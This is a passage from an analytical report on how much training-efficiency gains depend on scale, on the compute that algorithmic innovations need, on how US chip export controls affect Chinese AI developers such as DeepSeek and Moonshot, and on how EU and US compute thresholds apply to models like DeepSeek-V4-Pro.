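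The results support that conclusion for small models, but the division into two categories is doubtful. A gain that doesn't depend on compute should stay constant, but the combined gain of the first three changes fell by almost half when the model doubled in size. The figures of 0.93 and 0.96 also don't fit the paper's definition, because both methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline and should therefore have had gains of at least 1. The team stopped training after 50,000 steps, compared with about 600,000 for a full run, so the figures could change with longer training.

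Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran a broader set of tests on a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. In these tests, called ablations, they removed modern components one at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Moving normalisation to before each step gave the largest gain, a factor of 1.87. Rotary encoding gave 1.44, below the 1.7 that Sanderson and colleagues had estimated from published results. A newer activation function, the simple formula applied to each intermediate number, gave 1.17. Different schedules for reducing the size of the training adjustments changed efficiency by less than 5%.

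If the gains from each change were independent, all the changes since the design that preceded the transformer would together make training 21.7 times as efficient, but the researchers measured 7.9 times. For changes to the transformer itself since 2017, multiplying the individual gains gives 3.55 times, but the researchers measured 1.33 times.

Gundlach and colleagues suspect that modern components depend on each other. They compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Suppose a model with two new components needs 10 days of training, a model with neither needs 16, and a model with only one needs 20 because new and old components don't work well together. Removing either new component doubles the training time, so multiplying the two gains predicts a 4-fold improvement, but the actual improvement is 1.6-fold.

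The size of the shortfall depends on how Gundlach and colleagues measured it. They took the figures 7.9 and 1.33 from curves fitted across many model sizes, while single training runs give 5.9 and 2.7. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, which combined only three changes, multiplying the individual effects overestimated the combined effect by less than a tenth.

Gundlach and colleagues combine a 7.9-fold gain with generous estimates from other studies for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total is a 76-fold gain at small scale between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year. This modest total matters most to developers with little compute. The 3-fold estimate gives a 22,000-fold gain over the same years, almost 300 times as much.

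### Most of the gain appears at large scale

To explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues tested whether some gains grow with compute. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million. For each design, they fitted the curve:

L − 1.9 = A × C^−α

L is the loss, C the training compute and A a constant, while 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α, which describes how quickly the loss falls with more compute, was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the gain gives:

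f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the easier of two targets, and 29 times less to reach the harder one.

A transformer without the components added since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern transformer. Those components therefore give about the same gain at every scale tested. Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into adjustments to the model's weights, also had little effect on the exponent.

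The other change whose benefit depends on scale is in how developers divide training compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, a DeepMind team showed with its Chinchilla model that developers should increase parameters and training text in about equal proportion. By the formulas in Gundlach and colleagues' appendix, a developer with 10^23 operations would have trained about 220 billion parameters on 75 billion tokens under the first rule, and 15 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens under the second. The second rule is about seven times as efficient as the first at that scale, but only 1.2 times as efficient at 10^20 operations.

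Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated all the gains to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes, including mixtures of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains in this reconstruction multiply. The first two changes, both scale-dependent, account for 88% of the total. An LSTM would need about 4 × 10^25 operations to match what the best of these methods achieves with 1.3 × 10^22. At 10^16 operations, the total gain over about a decade could be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would bring in ten years.

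The conclusion rests on very small models. The largest transformer run took about 2 × 10^17 operations, counting 6 per parameter per token, so the extrapolation extends the curves about 65,000-fold. Small errors in the exponents grow over that range. If the true gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10^16 operations. Better settings for large LSTMs could also narrow the gap, since few researchers have studied how to scale them. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every variation, so the ranking of the changes is more reliable than the estimate of the total gain.

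The reconstruction also falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5. Some of this gap could come from mixtures of experts, which Gundlach and colleagues credit with at most a 2-fold gain. Sanderson and colleagues estimate 7- to 11-fold from published results, but the upper figure comes from comparing the training times of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama, which also differ in many other ways. In a more controlled test in 2025, Ant Group measured a saving of more than 7-fold for a very sparse design. If that figure applied here too, the gap would shrink to a factor of less than 2.

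Better data could explain part of the rest. Epoch AI argues that developers have replaced raw web text with filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. It also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent methods alone can't explain. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and their study ends in 2023, before reasoning models became common.

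For a developer with few chips, the source of an efficiency gain therefore matters as much as its size. It gets only a small part of the transformer's advantage over older designs. It might get most of the benefit of good data, because a well-chosen or distilled dataset also helps a small model. But that benefit may also depend on scale, and nobody has tested this as systematically for data as for architecture.

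When gains depend on scale, the yearly rate of improvement also depends on which older architecture is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with more compute each year. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow relative to dense transformers, because the researchers estimate that gain as 2-fold at every scale. The developer in this example uses more compute each year but invents nothing new. If much of the measured progress comes from increasing compute in this way, a developer whose compute stops growing will improve more slowly than the usual rates suggest.

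### How much compute new methods take to develop

A developer with few chips could try to invent its own methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute this takes, based on 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, it calculates the total operations in the original paper's experiments and the combined peak speed of the hardware they ran on.

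| Innovation | Operations in the experiments | Hardware (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation (2019) | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| ZeRO, which spreads training data structures over many chips (2020) | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |

The team that invented the transformer used eight chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A single H100 at 40% utilisation could repeat all their experiments in little more than a day. ZeRO's inventors, by contrast, needed many chips to test their method, though they didn't need to train whole models. A quarter of the 36 innovations required negligible computation.

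Barnett then asked how many of the innovations hypothetical compute limits would have blocked. Either a cap on operations at the level of GPT-2's training run or a cap on hardware at eight H100s would have ruled out about half of them. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough chips for this kind of research.

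But counting innovations doesn't show how much each one contributed. The transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues credit with 72% of the gain, would have been possible under both caps. The Chinchilla work would not have been, because its final model alone took about 6 × 10^23 operations, hundreds of times as many as GPT-2. So a cap could allow most inventions but still prevent the experiments that show how to use them at scale.

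Barnett's figures also understate how much compute the innovations required. They leave out failed experiments, earlier research that each invention built on, and later tests at larger scale. They don't cover closed models, whose developers may use much more compute for research. But researchers with less compute would probably have run their experiments more efficiently, so some of the innovations counted as blocked might have appeared anyway.

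Among innovations that needed significant computation, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. Computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips don't explain the increase. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s, somewhat more than the roughly 750 at which the US rental limit begins. Barnett thinks caps at those levels could slow progress.

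A developer with a few hundred chips can still produce useful inventions, but it has trouble telling which ones will work in a much larger model. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an improvement whose benefit depends on scale may look modest, or even harmful, in a small test. The developer can avoid some large-scale testing by adopting methods that others have already tested at scale and published, as DeepSeek did. Only 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek.

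## Chinese models and the effect of chip export controls

US export controls are the largest test so far of whether better software can make up for a shortage of chips. Chinese developers have kept releasing models that trail the best American ones by months rather than years, and both critics and supporters of the controls cite these models as evidence for their views.

The effect of the export controls is the difference between today's Chinese models and the ones the same developers would have built if they could have bought any chip. The effect of software workarounds is the difference between today's models and the ones those developers could have trained on the same chips with older methods. Nobody can observe either alternative, so every estimate depends on assumptions.

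Chips may not explain the whole gap, either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, that Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of American salaries, and that China's industry for specialised training data is at an early stage. These disadvantages would hold Chinese developers back even with unlimited chips. But the causes overlap. Qian also lists the compute shortage as one reason Chinese labs struggle to recruit researchers from the US, since it gives researchers less freedom to test ideas.

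### Which chips Chinese companies could buy

The table shows the best NVIDIA chip that Chinese companies could legally import in each period, with its peak 16-bit arithmetic rate relative to the H100.

| Period | Chip | Arithmetic rate | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until autumn 2022 | A100 | 32% | None |
| 2023, until October | H800 | 100% | Slower links between chips |
| From late 2023 | H20 | 15% | Slower arithmetic |
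| January to November 2026 | H200 | 100% | US licence and Chinese import permission |

The first version of the rules let Chinese developers buy chips about three times as fast as the A100s they had bought before. According to RAND, the Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month but did not correct it until October 2023. The best legal chip became much slower only after that correction. The US government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then relented that summer.

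In December 2025, President Trump said that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions that followed in January. NVIDIA could ship at most half as many chips to China and Macau as to customers in the US, and a third party in the US had to test the chips going to China and Macau. Chips that entered the US on their way to China also faced a 25% tariff.

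The US approved ten Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200, but Beijing also restricted imports because it wants Chinese companies to use domestic chips. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible. China approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

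By November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by Financial Express. On 17 November, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

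The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed data-centre chips to China for the quarter that ended in October. That would be $4,000 per chip, far below the price of a data-centre GPU. At an assumed $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 chips. Unless NVIDIA sold most of the chips in other quarters, the Hong Kong figure is probably too high.

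Even 10,000 H200s at 40% utilisation would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, three times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took. Beijing held such chips back, accepting slower AI development in exchange for more demand for Chinese chips. Any shortage of chips in China in 2026 is therefore due to both Beijing's choice and American rules.

### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million paid for

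Much of the debate about the controls goes back to the estimate that DeepSeek-V3's final training cost $5.576 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, or 57 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. The estimate assumes a rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

The $5.6 million figure is a reasonable price for renting the chips during V3's training run. It excludes earlier research and experiments, salaries, data and the purchase of the cluster. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the 2,048 H800s would have cost about $61 million before any servers or network equipment. A developer could repeat V3 from the published description for about $5.6 million in rent, but would have needed far more money to work out the method independently.

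DeepSeek's H800 chips were legal because NVIDIA could sell them in China until October 2023. The export controls don't restrict later use, so DeepSeek could keep training on them after the US banned new sales.

RAND argues that earlier action would have left DeepSeek with H20s. At the same utilisation, pretraining V3 on 2,048 chips would have taken about a year instead of 54 days, and finishing in 54 days would have required about 14,000 chips. These estimates probably overstate the handicap, because the H20 kept the full link speed that NVIDIA had cut on the H800, and a chip with slower arithmetic is easier to keep supplied with data. Still, no software technique available to DeepSeek would have made up for most of the 6.7-fold difference in arithmetic speed.

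V3 also looks less surprising given the general trend in efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train and that V3, released 21 months later, took 3.4 × 10^24, about a sixth as many. If methods improve 3-fold a year, which is the lowest of the main estimates, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen 7-fold in that time. V3 was better than GPT-4, so DeepSeek beat that rate, but the higher estimates would easily account for the difference.

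### How far behind Chinese models are

Most measurements of the gap are based on the oldest American model that a Chinese model can match. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, uses its own set of tests. AISI, CAISI's British counterpart, covers only hacking and related skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Barry uses a version of the ECI for the same field in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

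| Source | Models | Measure | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 | Its own estimate | 3–6 |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023–2025 | ECI | 7 on average (4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, early 2026 | ECI | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Overall capability | About 6 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Cyber tasks | 4–7 |
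| Barry | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Cyber version of the ECI | 6–7 |

CAISI gives GLM-5.2's position as similar to GPT-5.2, and the six months in the table are the time between the two releases.

DeepSeek and CAISI disagree about V4. CAISI has the stronger method, since two of its nine tests use questions that developers can't have trained on. Developers also tend to publish comparisons on tests where they do well. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, which would put it only about two months behind. But CAISI is part of a government that wants its export controls to look effective, and its result is at the high end of the range.

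The lag in months depends on how fast the leading models were improving, so a short lag can accompany a large gap in scores. Epoch AI reports that the four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. The leaders improved so much in those five months that GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after K2.6, scored almost 8 points higher.

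AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had since shrunk. Barry's later figure for GLM-5.3 is slightly higher, but it comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test in which Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models. CAISI cautions that K3's score rests on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

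K3 looked much closer to the frontier on general tests. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that K3 ranked third in the world in July on an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had released new models.

Bloomberg Intelligence puts the best Chinese models about 3% behind on benchmarks, compared with 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, as Inc. Russia reports. This is the most favourable recent figure for China. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. But percentage gaps can't be converted into months of lag, and they shrink automatically as leading models approach a test's maximum score. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks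 for the whole history of AI, because each benchmark reflects what mattered when it was designed.

A lag of four to eight months in general capability fits most of this evidence. In late November, Ahmed (2026) forecast in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to nine months.

### A short lag despite much less compute

Chinese developers have reached this position with far less training compute than the American leaders, judging by Epoch AI's estimates.

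| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 144.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Epoch AI labels the compute figures for the first three models speculative. If the figures are roughly right, Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with an eleventh of the compute. It beat Grok 4 with less than an eightieth of that model's compute, although Grok 4 used an unusually large amount for its score.

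If developers in both countries always had equally good methods, the delay caused by an 11-fold disadvantage would depend on how fast those methods improve. A developer would need 27 months to make up for it if methods improved 3-fold a year, 10 or 11 months at 16-fold, and about 7 months at 60-fold. K2.5 scored between two OpenAI models, o3 from April 2025 and GPT-5 from August 2025, so its actual lag was six to nine months, which fits only the 60-fold rate.

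One explanation is that methods for catching up improve that fast. Another is that the estimates miss some of the compute behind Chinese models, such as the compute that went into American models whose outputs the Chinese models learned from. These figures can't show how much each contributes. Better methods probably account for much of the progress, since GPT-4, from 2023, took over three times as much compute as K2.5 and scored only 126. But American developers can apply the same methods to more chips, so the gap to the newest models remains.

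### Where the computing power came from

Software explains how Chinese developers overcame the controls only to the extent that they trained on chips still available to them under the controls, and several had other sources of chips.

**Stockpiles.** DeepSeek already had a cluster of 10,000 A100s before the controls. Its combined peak rate was about one and a half times that of the 2,048 H800s that trained V3, which left plenty of room for experiments. RAND suggests the cluster may explain some of DeepSeek's efficiency gains. China also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Reports of a US ban appeared in July 2024, but the government didn't impose it until December.

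The consultant Paul Triolo told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on overseas data centres with advanced NVIDIA chips. Other Chinese developers combine NVIDIA and domestic hardware. Until the US rule of November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they couldn't import. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is therefore weak evidence that software can replace chips.

**Smuggling.** *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes third-party sellers in China who get chips by buying surplus stock or using foreign companies as fronts. It also reports that a team linked to Tencent used eight H100s for a video-game model. This shows that the team had access to H100s, but eight are too few to train a large language model in any useful time. The total number of smuggled chips is uncertain.

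**Domestic chips.** Huawei's chips add a lot of inference capacity, which frees NVIDIA chips for training. So far, Huawei's chips have contributed much less to training leading models.

**American models' outputs.** Two unnamed people told Reuters, in a story carried by The Business Times, that safeguards against distillation had slowed Chinese developers. One said the safeguards were part of the reason Z.ai missed the November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. The other said Moonshot had turned to Google's and Meta's models because it could no longer get enough data from OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If this is right, part of the apparent efficiency of Chinese training came from using text that American models had already spent compute to generate. Moonshot has denied that K3's gains came from distillation.

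It is hard to add up these sources, because a company may have used all of them for the same model. But V3 ran on chips that were nearly as good as H100s, and Moonshot rented actual H100s. A better test of software would be a strong model that a Chinese company trained entirely on H20s.

### The case that software makes controls futile

Gupta and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, believe Tencent's Hunyuan-Large is an example of a capable model trained on weaker chips. Tencent released it in November 2024, when it was the largest open-weight mixture-of-experts model, and said it had trained the model on H20s. Hunyuan-Large outperformed Meta's Llama 3.1 on several benchmarks.

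Their argument applies beyond this one model. An export rule has to define forbidden chips by some number, such as their arithmetic rate. Software keeps raising what permitted chips can do, so the number becomes outdated, the government has to ban another chip, and the cycle repeats. They point to American university labs, which also produce good research on old or weak hardware. Memory can matter more than speed for such work, and the H20 has more memory than the standard H100.

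Hunyuan-Large shows that a large model can be trained without H100s, but the paper overstates the H20's performance. It puts the chip at three-quarters of the H100's performance, while its 16-bit arithmetic rate is only about 15% of the H100's. Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large, which uses 52 billion active parameters, on about 7 trillion tokens. At 40% utilisation, completing that run in two months would take about 7,100 H20s, compared with 1,100 H100s. Tencent could manage that for one model, but the same ratio applies to every experiment and every later model.

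Identifying the chip also depends on Tencent's word. Gupta and colleagues ruled out AMD's chips, older NVIDIA generations and gaming cards by examining the training code, but they acknowledge that they can't distinguish an H20 from an A100 or H100 this way.

A bigger problem is that the techniques they list, including 16-bit training, mixtures of experts and splitting a model's data structures across chips, are standard everywhere, and American developers use them on better hardware. These techniques let a developer with H20s train a good model, but they don't cancel out the advantage of H100s. The comparison with universities supports this, since university labs invent many useful methods but don't train the leading models.

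### The case that scarcity makes Chinese developers better

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may speed up China's progress in AI. Companies with plenty of chips have little reason to use them efficiently. DeepSeek's engineers knew they couldn't improve their model just by buying more chips, so they looked for efficient methods that richer competitors had neglected. When China eventually makes its own advanced chips, its engineers will already be used to working efficiently.

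RAND replies that American companies also work on efficiency, because every developer has a fixed budget and wants to get the most from it. They have released many small, cheap models even though export controls don't limit their supply of chips. If a lack of compute were an advantage, the startups with the fewest chips would lead the field. Scarcity may encourage engineers to look for better methods, but it also leaves them with fewer chips to test their ideas.

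V3's development supports parts of both arguments. The H800's slow chip-to-chip links led DeepSeek to overlap communication with computation and to send each token to at most four servers. But a developer with H100s would have needed these techniques less, and DeepSeek dropped the four-server limit in V4. Latent attention, which saves memory on any chip, is the kind of invention Brookings has in mind. Because DeepSeek published it, American companies can use it too.

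The prediction about future Chinese chips is harder to dismiss. The controls give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from NVIDIA. Analysts AFP interviewed in November expected the latest restrictions to speed up the move to domestic chips (The Straits Times, *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*). But Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests it would have pushed companies towards Chinese chips even if Washington had allowed unlimited sales.

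### The case that controls take effect late and limit total capacity

RAND argues that the controls reduce each year's supply of computing power, with effects that add up over time, but don't stop anyone from training a particular model. Existing chips keep working for years after a ban, so the first affected models appear long after it. On this view, V3 came too early to count as a failure of the controls, since DeepSeek trained it on chips from before the H800 ban.

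Total capacity matters because training a finished model is only one use of chips. A company with 100,000 H100s could do almost 50 training runs of V3's size at once. It can use that capacity to test more ideas, serve more customers or generate more attempts for reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis, cited by Qian, estimates that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and projects a share of 55% in late 2026. Comparing only pretraining runs therefore misses much of what a larger supply of chips can do. Qian considers the volume of advanced chips and memory China's binding constraint, and doubts that cheap electricity can make up for the shortage.

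Chinese executives' statements mostly support this view. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has called "the embargo on high-end chips" his company's main constraint, even though DeepSeek has a record of working around it. In November 2026, executives at Tencent and Alibaba told investors that Chinese labs would increasingly have to rely on domestic chips. Their statements are weaker evidence because they concern where the chips will come from, not whether there will be enough. Executives may also exaggerate a shortage to excuse delays or win state support.

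Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. According to one of Reuters' unnamed sources, the company expects that to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, which capacity within China couldn't replace. The source thought the next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around the middle of 2027. The Business Times relays a report that Moonshot had cancelled a $150 million deal for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The longer expected wait between releases suggests that Moonshot doesn't think better software could make up for the lost chips.

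A weakness of RAND's argument is that it can explain almost any result. Its supporters can treat a Chinese lag as evidence that the controls work, and point to a loophole or too little time if Chinese models keep up. The US banned the H800 three years ago, yet Chinese models' lag on AISI's cyber tests has shrunk since 2025. Supporters may be right to blame overseas data centres, but if a new loophole opens every year, the controls may never have the effect supporters predict.

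The controls also matter much less for some parts of the industry. Jia Zijian, founder of a Chinese education company, told AFP that the latest rules had barely affected firms that build AI into their products. Few of them train models, and those that do can manage without the most powerful chips.

### What would separate these views

The November rule cuts off much of Chinese developers' access to overseas computing power, so 2027 should show the effect of export controls more clearly than earlier years. Lin reports that operators who already provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies need permission by 17 February to continue. If software can replace chips, Chinese models should stay four to eight months behind even after developers lose that capacity. If scarcity makes the developers better, the gap should shrink, and American companies should adopt more methods from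 China. If the controls work by limiting total computing capacity, the gap should widen, particularly for flagship models that need large pretraining runs.

The tests should include questions that developers haven't seen, as CAISI's do. Otherwise a developer short of compute could keep up on public benchmarks by training for them. One model to check is Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released in late November. Z.ai built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says a new design makes it as good as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If independent tests confirm that, it would be evidence that software can substitute for compute, provided the gain didn't come from training on another company's outputs.

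It will be difficult to separate the effect of the chip rules from that of safeguards against distillation, because American companies tightened their safeguards at about the same time as the US government tightened its rules. Kyle Chan's forecast that safeguards would mainly delay intermediate releases, while chip rules would mainly delay flagships, doesn't resolve this. Z.ai released the intermediate GLM-5.4 but delayed the flagship GLM-5.5, partly because of the safeguards, according to Reuters' source. The gap between American and Chinese models could also narrow even while the controls are working, if American companies voluntarily slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive has proposed.

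Chan calls the performance of Chinese models trained fully on domestic chips "the real benchmark going forward". Triolo considers 2027 critical because it should show whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. If a model trained fully on Chinese chips came within a few months of the American leaders, that would be strong evidence that the controls had stopped working, whether because of better software or better Chinese chips. To tell which, researchers would need to know the number of chips and the length of the run, and Chinese developers have rarely published both.

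## Legal thresholds measured in operations and chip performance

The European Union and two American states decide which AI developers have extra duties by counting the operations that went into training a model. The US Commerce Department decides which data centres need a licence to serve Chinese customers by adding up the performance of their chips. Both measures are simple enough to write into law, but a developer who knows how regulators calculate them can often get more capability without raising them.

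### What developers must count in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore carries systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, work to reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it applies the threshold, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

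A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, but not by arguing that its safeguards make a powerful model harmless. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

Developers have to estimate the total before the main pretraining run starts, because they have allocated the chips by then. The Commission lists what counts toward the total.

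| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and any other computing that directly changes the parameters | Training a teacher model for distillation |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer reuses or merges | Research that only teaches the engineers something |
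| | Evaluations, reward models and recomputing intermediate results to save memory |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the operations used to generate all 100. An operation counts the same at any precision, so training in 8 or 4 bits doesn't change the total. The developer's estimate of the total may be off by up to 30%.

The Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules since August 2026. A July amendment postponed other parts of the Act but not the duties for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

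### On which side of the line is DeepSeek-V4-Pro?

V4-Pro activates 49 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

6 × 49 × 10^9 × 33 × 10^12 ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

V4-Pro's training compute is 3% below the EU threshold. The Commission gives its formula for calculating training compute only for dense models, and the formula uses the total number of parameters. With V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion total parameters, the result would be 3.2 × 10^26 operations, about 33 times too high, so the developer of a sparse model has to count the operations in a training pass instead.

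V4-Pro crosses the threshold if training took 6.2 operations per active parameter per token instead of 6. The formula leaves out attention, and DeepSeek's engineers counted about 6.8 for V3. At that rate, V4-Pro's pretraining would take 1.1 × 10^25 operations. V4 has a different attention design, so V3's figure is only a guide. The extra layer that DeepSeek trains for drafting tokens may add another 1% or 2%.

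Post-training operations also count. In the final distillation stage, the student takes about 2 operations per active parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it, and a teacher of the same size takes 2 to evaluate it. That totals 490 billion operations per token, so about 600 billion tokens would close the gap even without counting attention operations.

It is less clear whether DeepSeek would have to count the training of the specialist models that it merged into V4 by distillation. The specialists served as teacher models, and the Commission exempts the training of teachers. But the Commission's general rule is to count all computing that contributed to a model's capabilities, and DeepSeek trained these specialists to produce V4.

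V4-Pro is probably above the threshold, but the permitted error makes the threshold hard to enforce. If DeepSeek reported 9.7 × 10^24 operations, the report would be acceptable even if the true figure were as high as 1.26 × 10^25. DeepSeek could also contest the presumption, since the US testing centre CAISI placed V4-Pro about eight months behind the leading models.

The classification matters particularly for open-weight models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers of free, open-source models can skip some documentation and, if they are outside the EU, don't have to appoint a representative there. They lose these exemptions if the model carries systemic risk.

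### The American threshold of 10^26

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 training operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under California's law, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. The law's strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

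V4-Pro's pretraining took about a tenth of this amount. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 is also below the threshold and Grok 4 is well above it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted around 20 models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2024 and none above 10^26.

### Twelve million TPP

US export rules measure chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

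TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate rate (trillions per second) × bit length

The formula contains a 2 because a multiply-accumulate is two operations, one multiplication and one addition. TPP is therefore the chip's peak rate in trillion FLOP/s multiplied by the bit length. An H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Halving the bit length to 8 doubles the rate to 1,979 trillion, so TPP is still 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

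The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, effective three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know the data centre gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it also covers customers from elsewhere that train or provide models for these companies.

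The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold into numbers of chips. The last column of the table gives each number multiplied by that chip's 16-bit rate.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Combined 16-bit rate (10^15 FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 750 |
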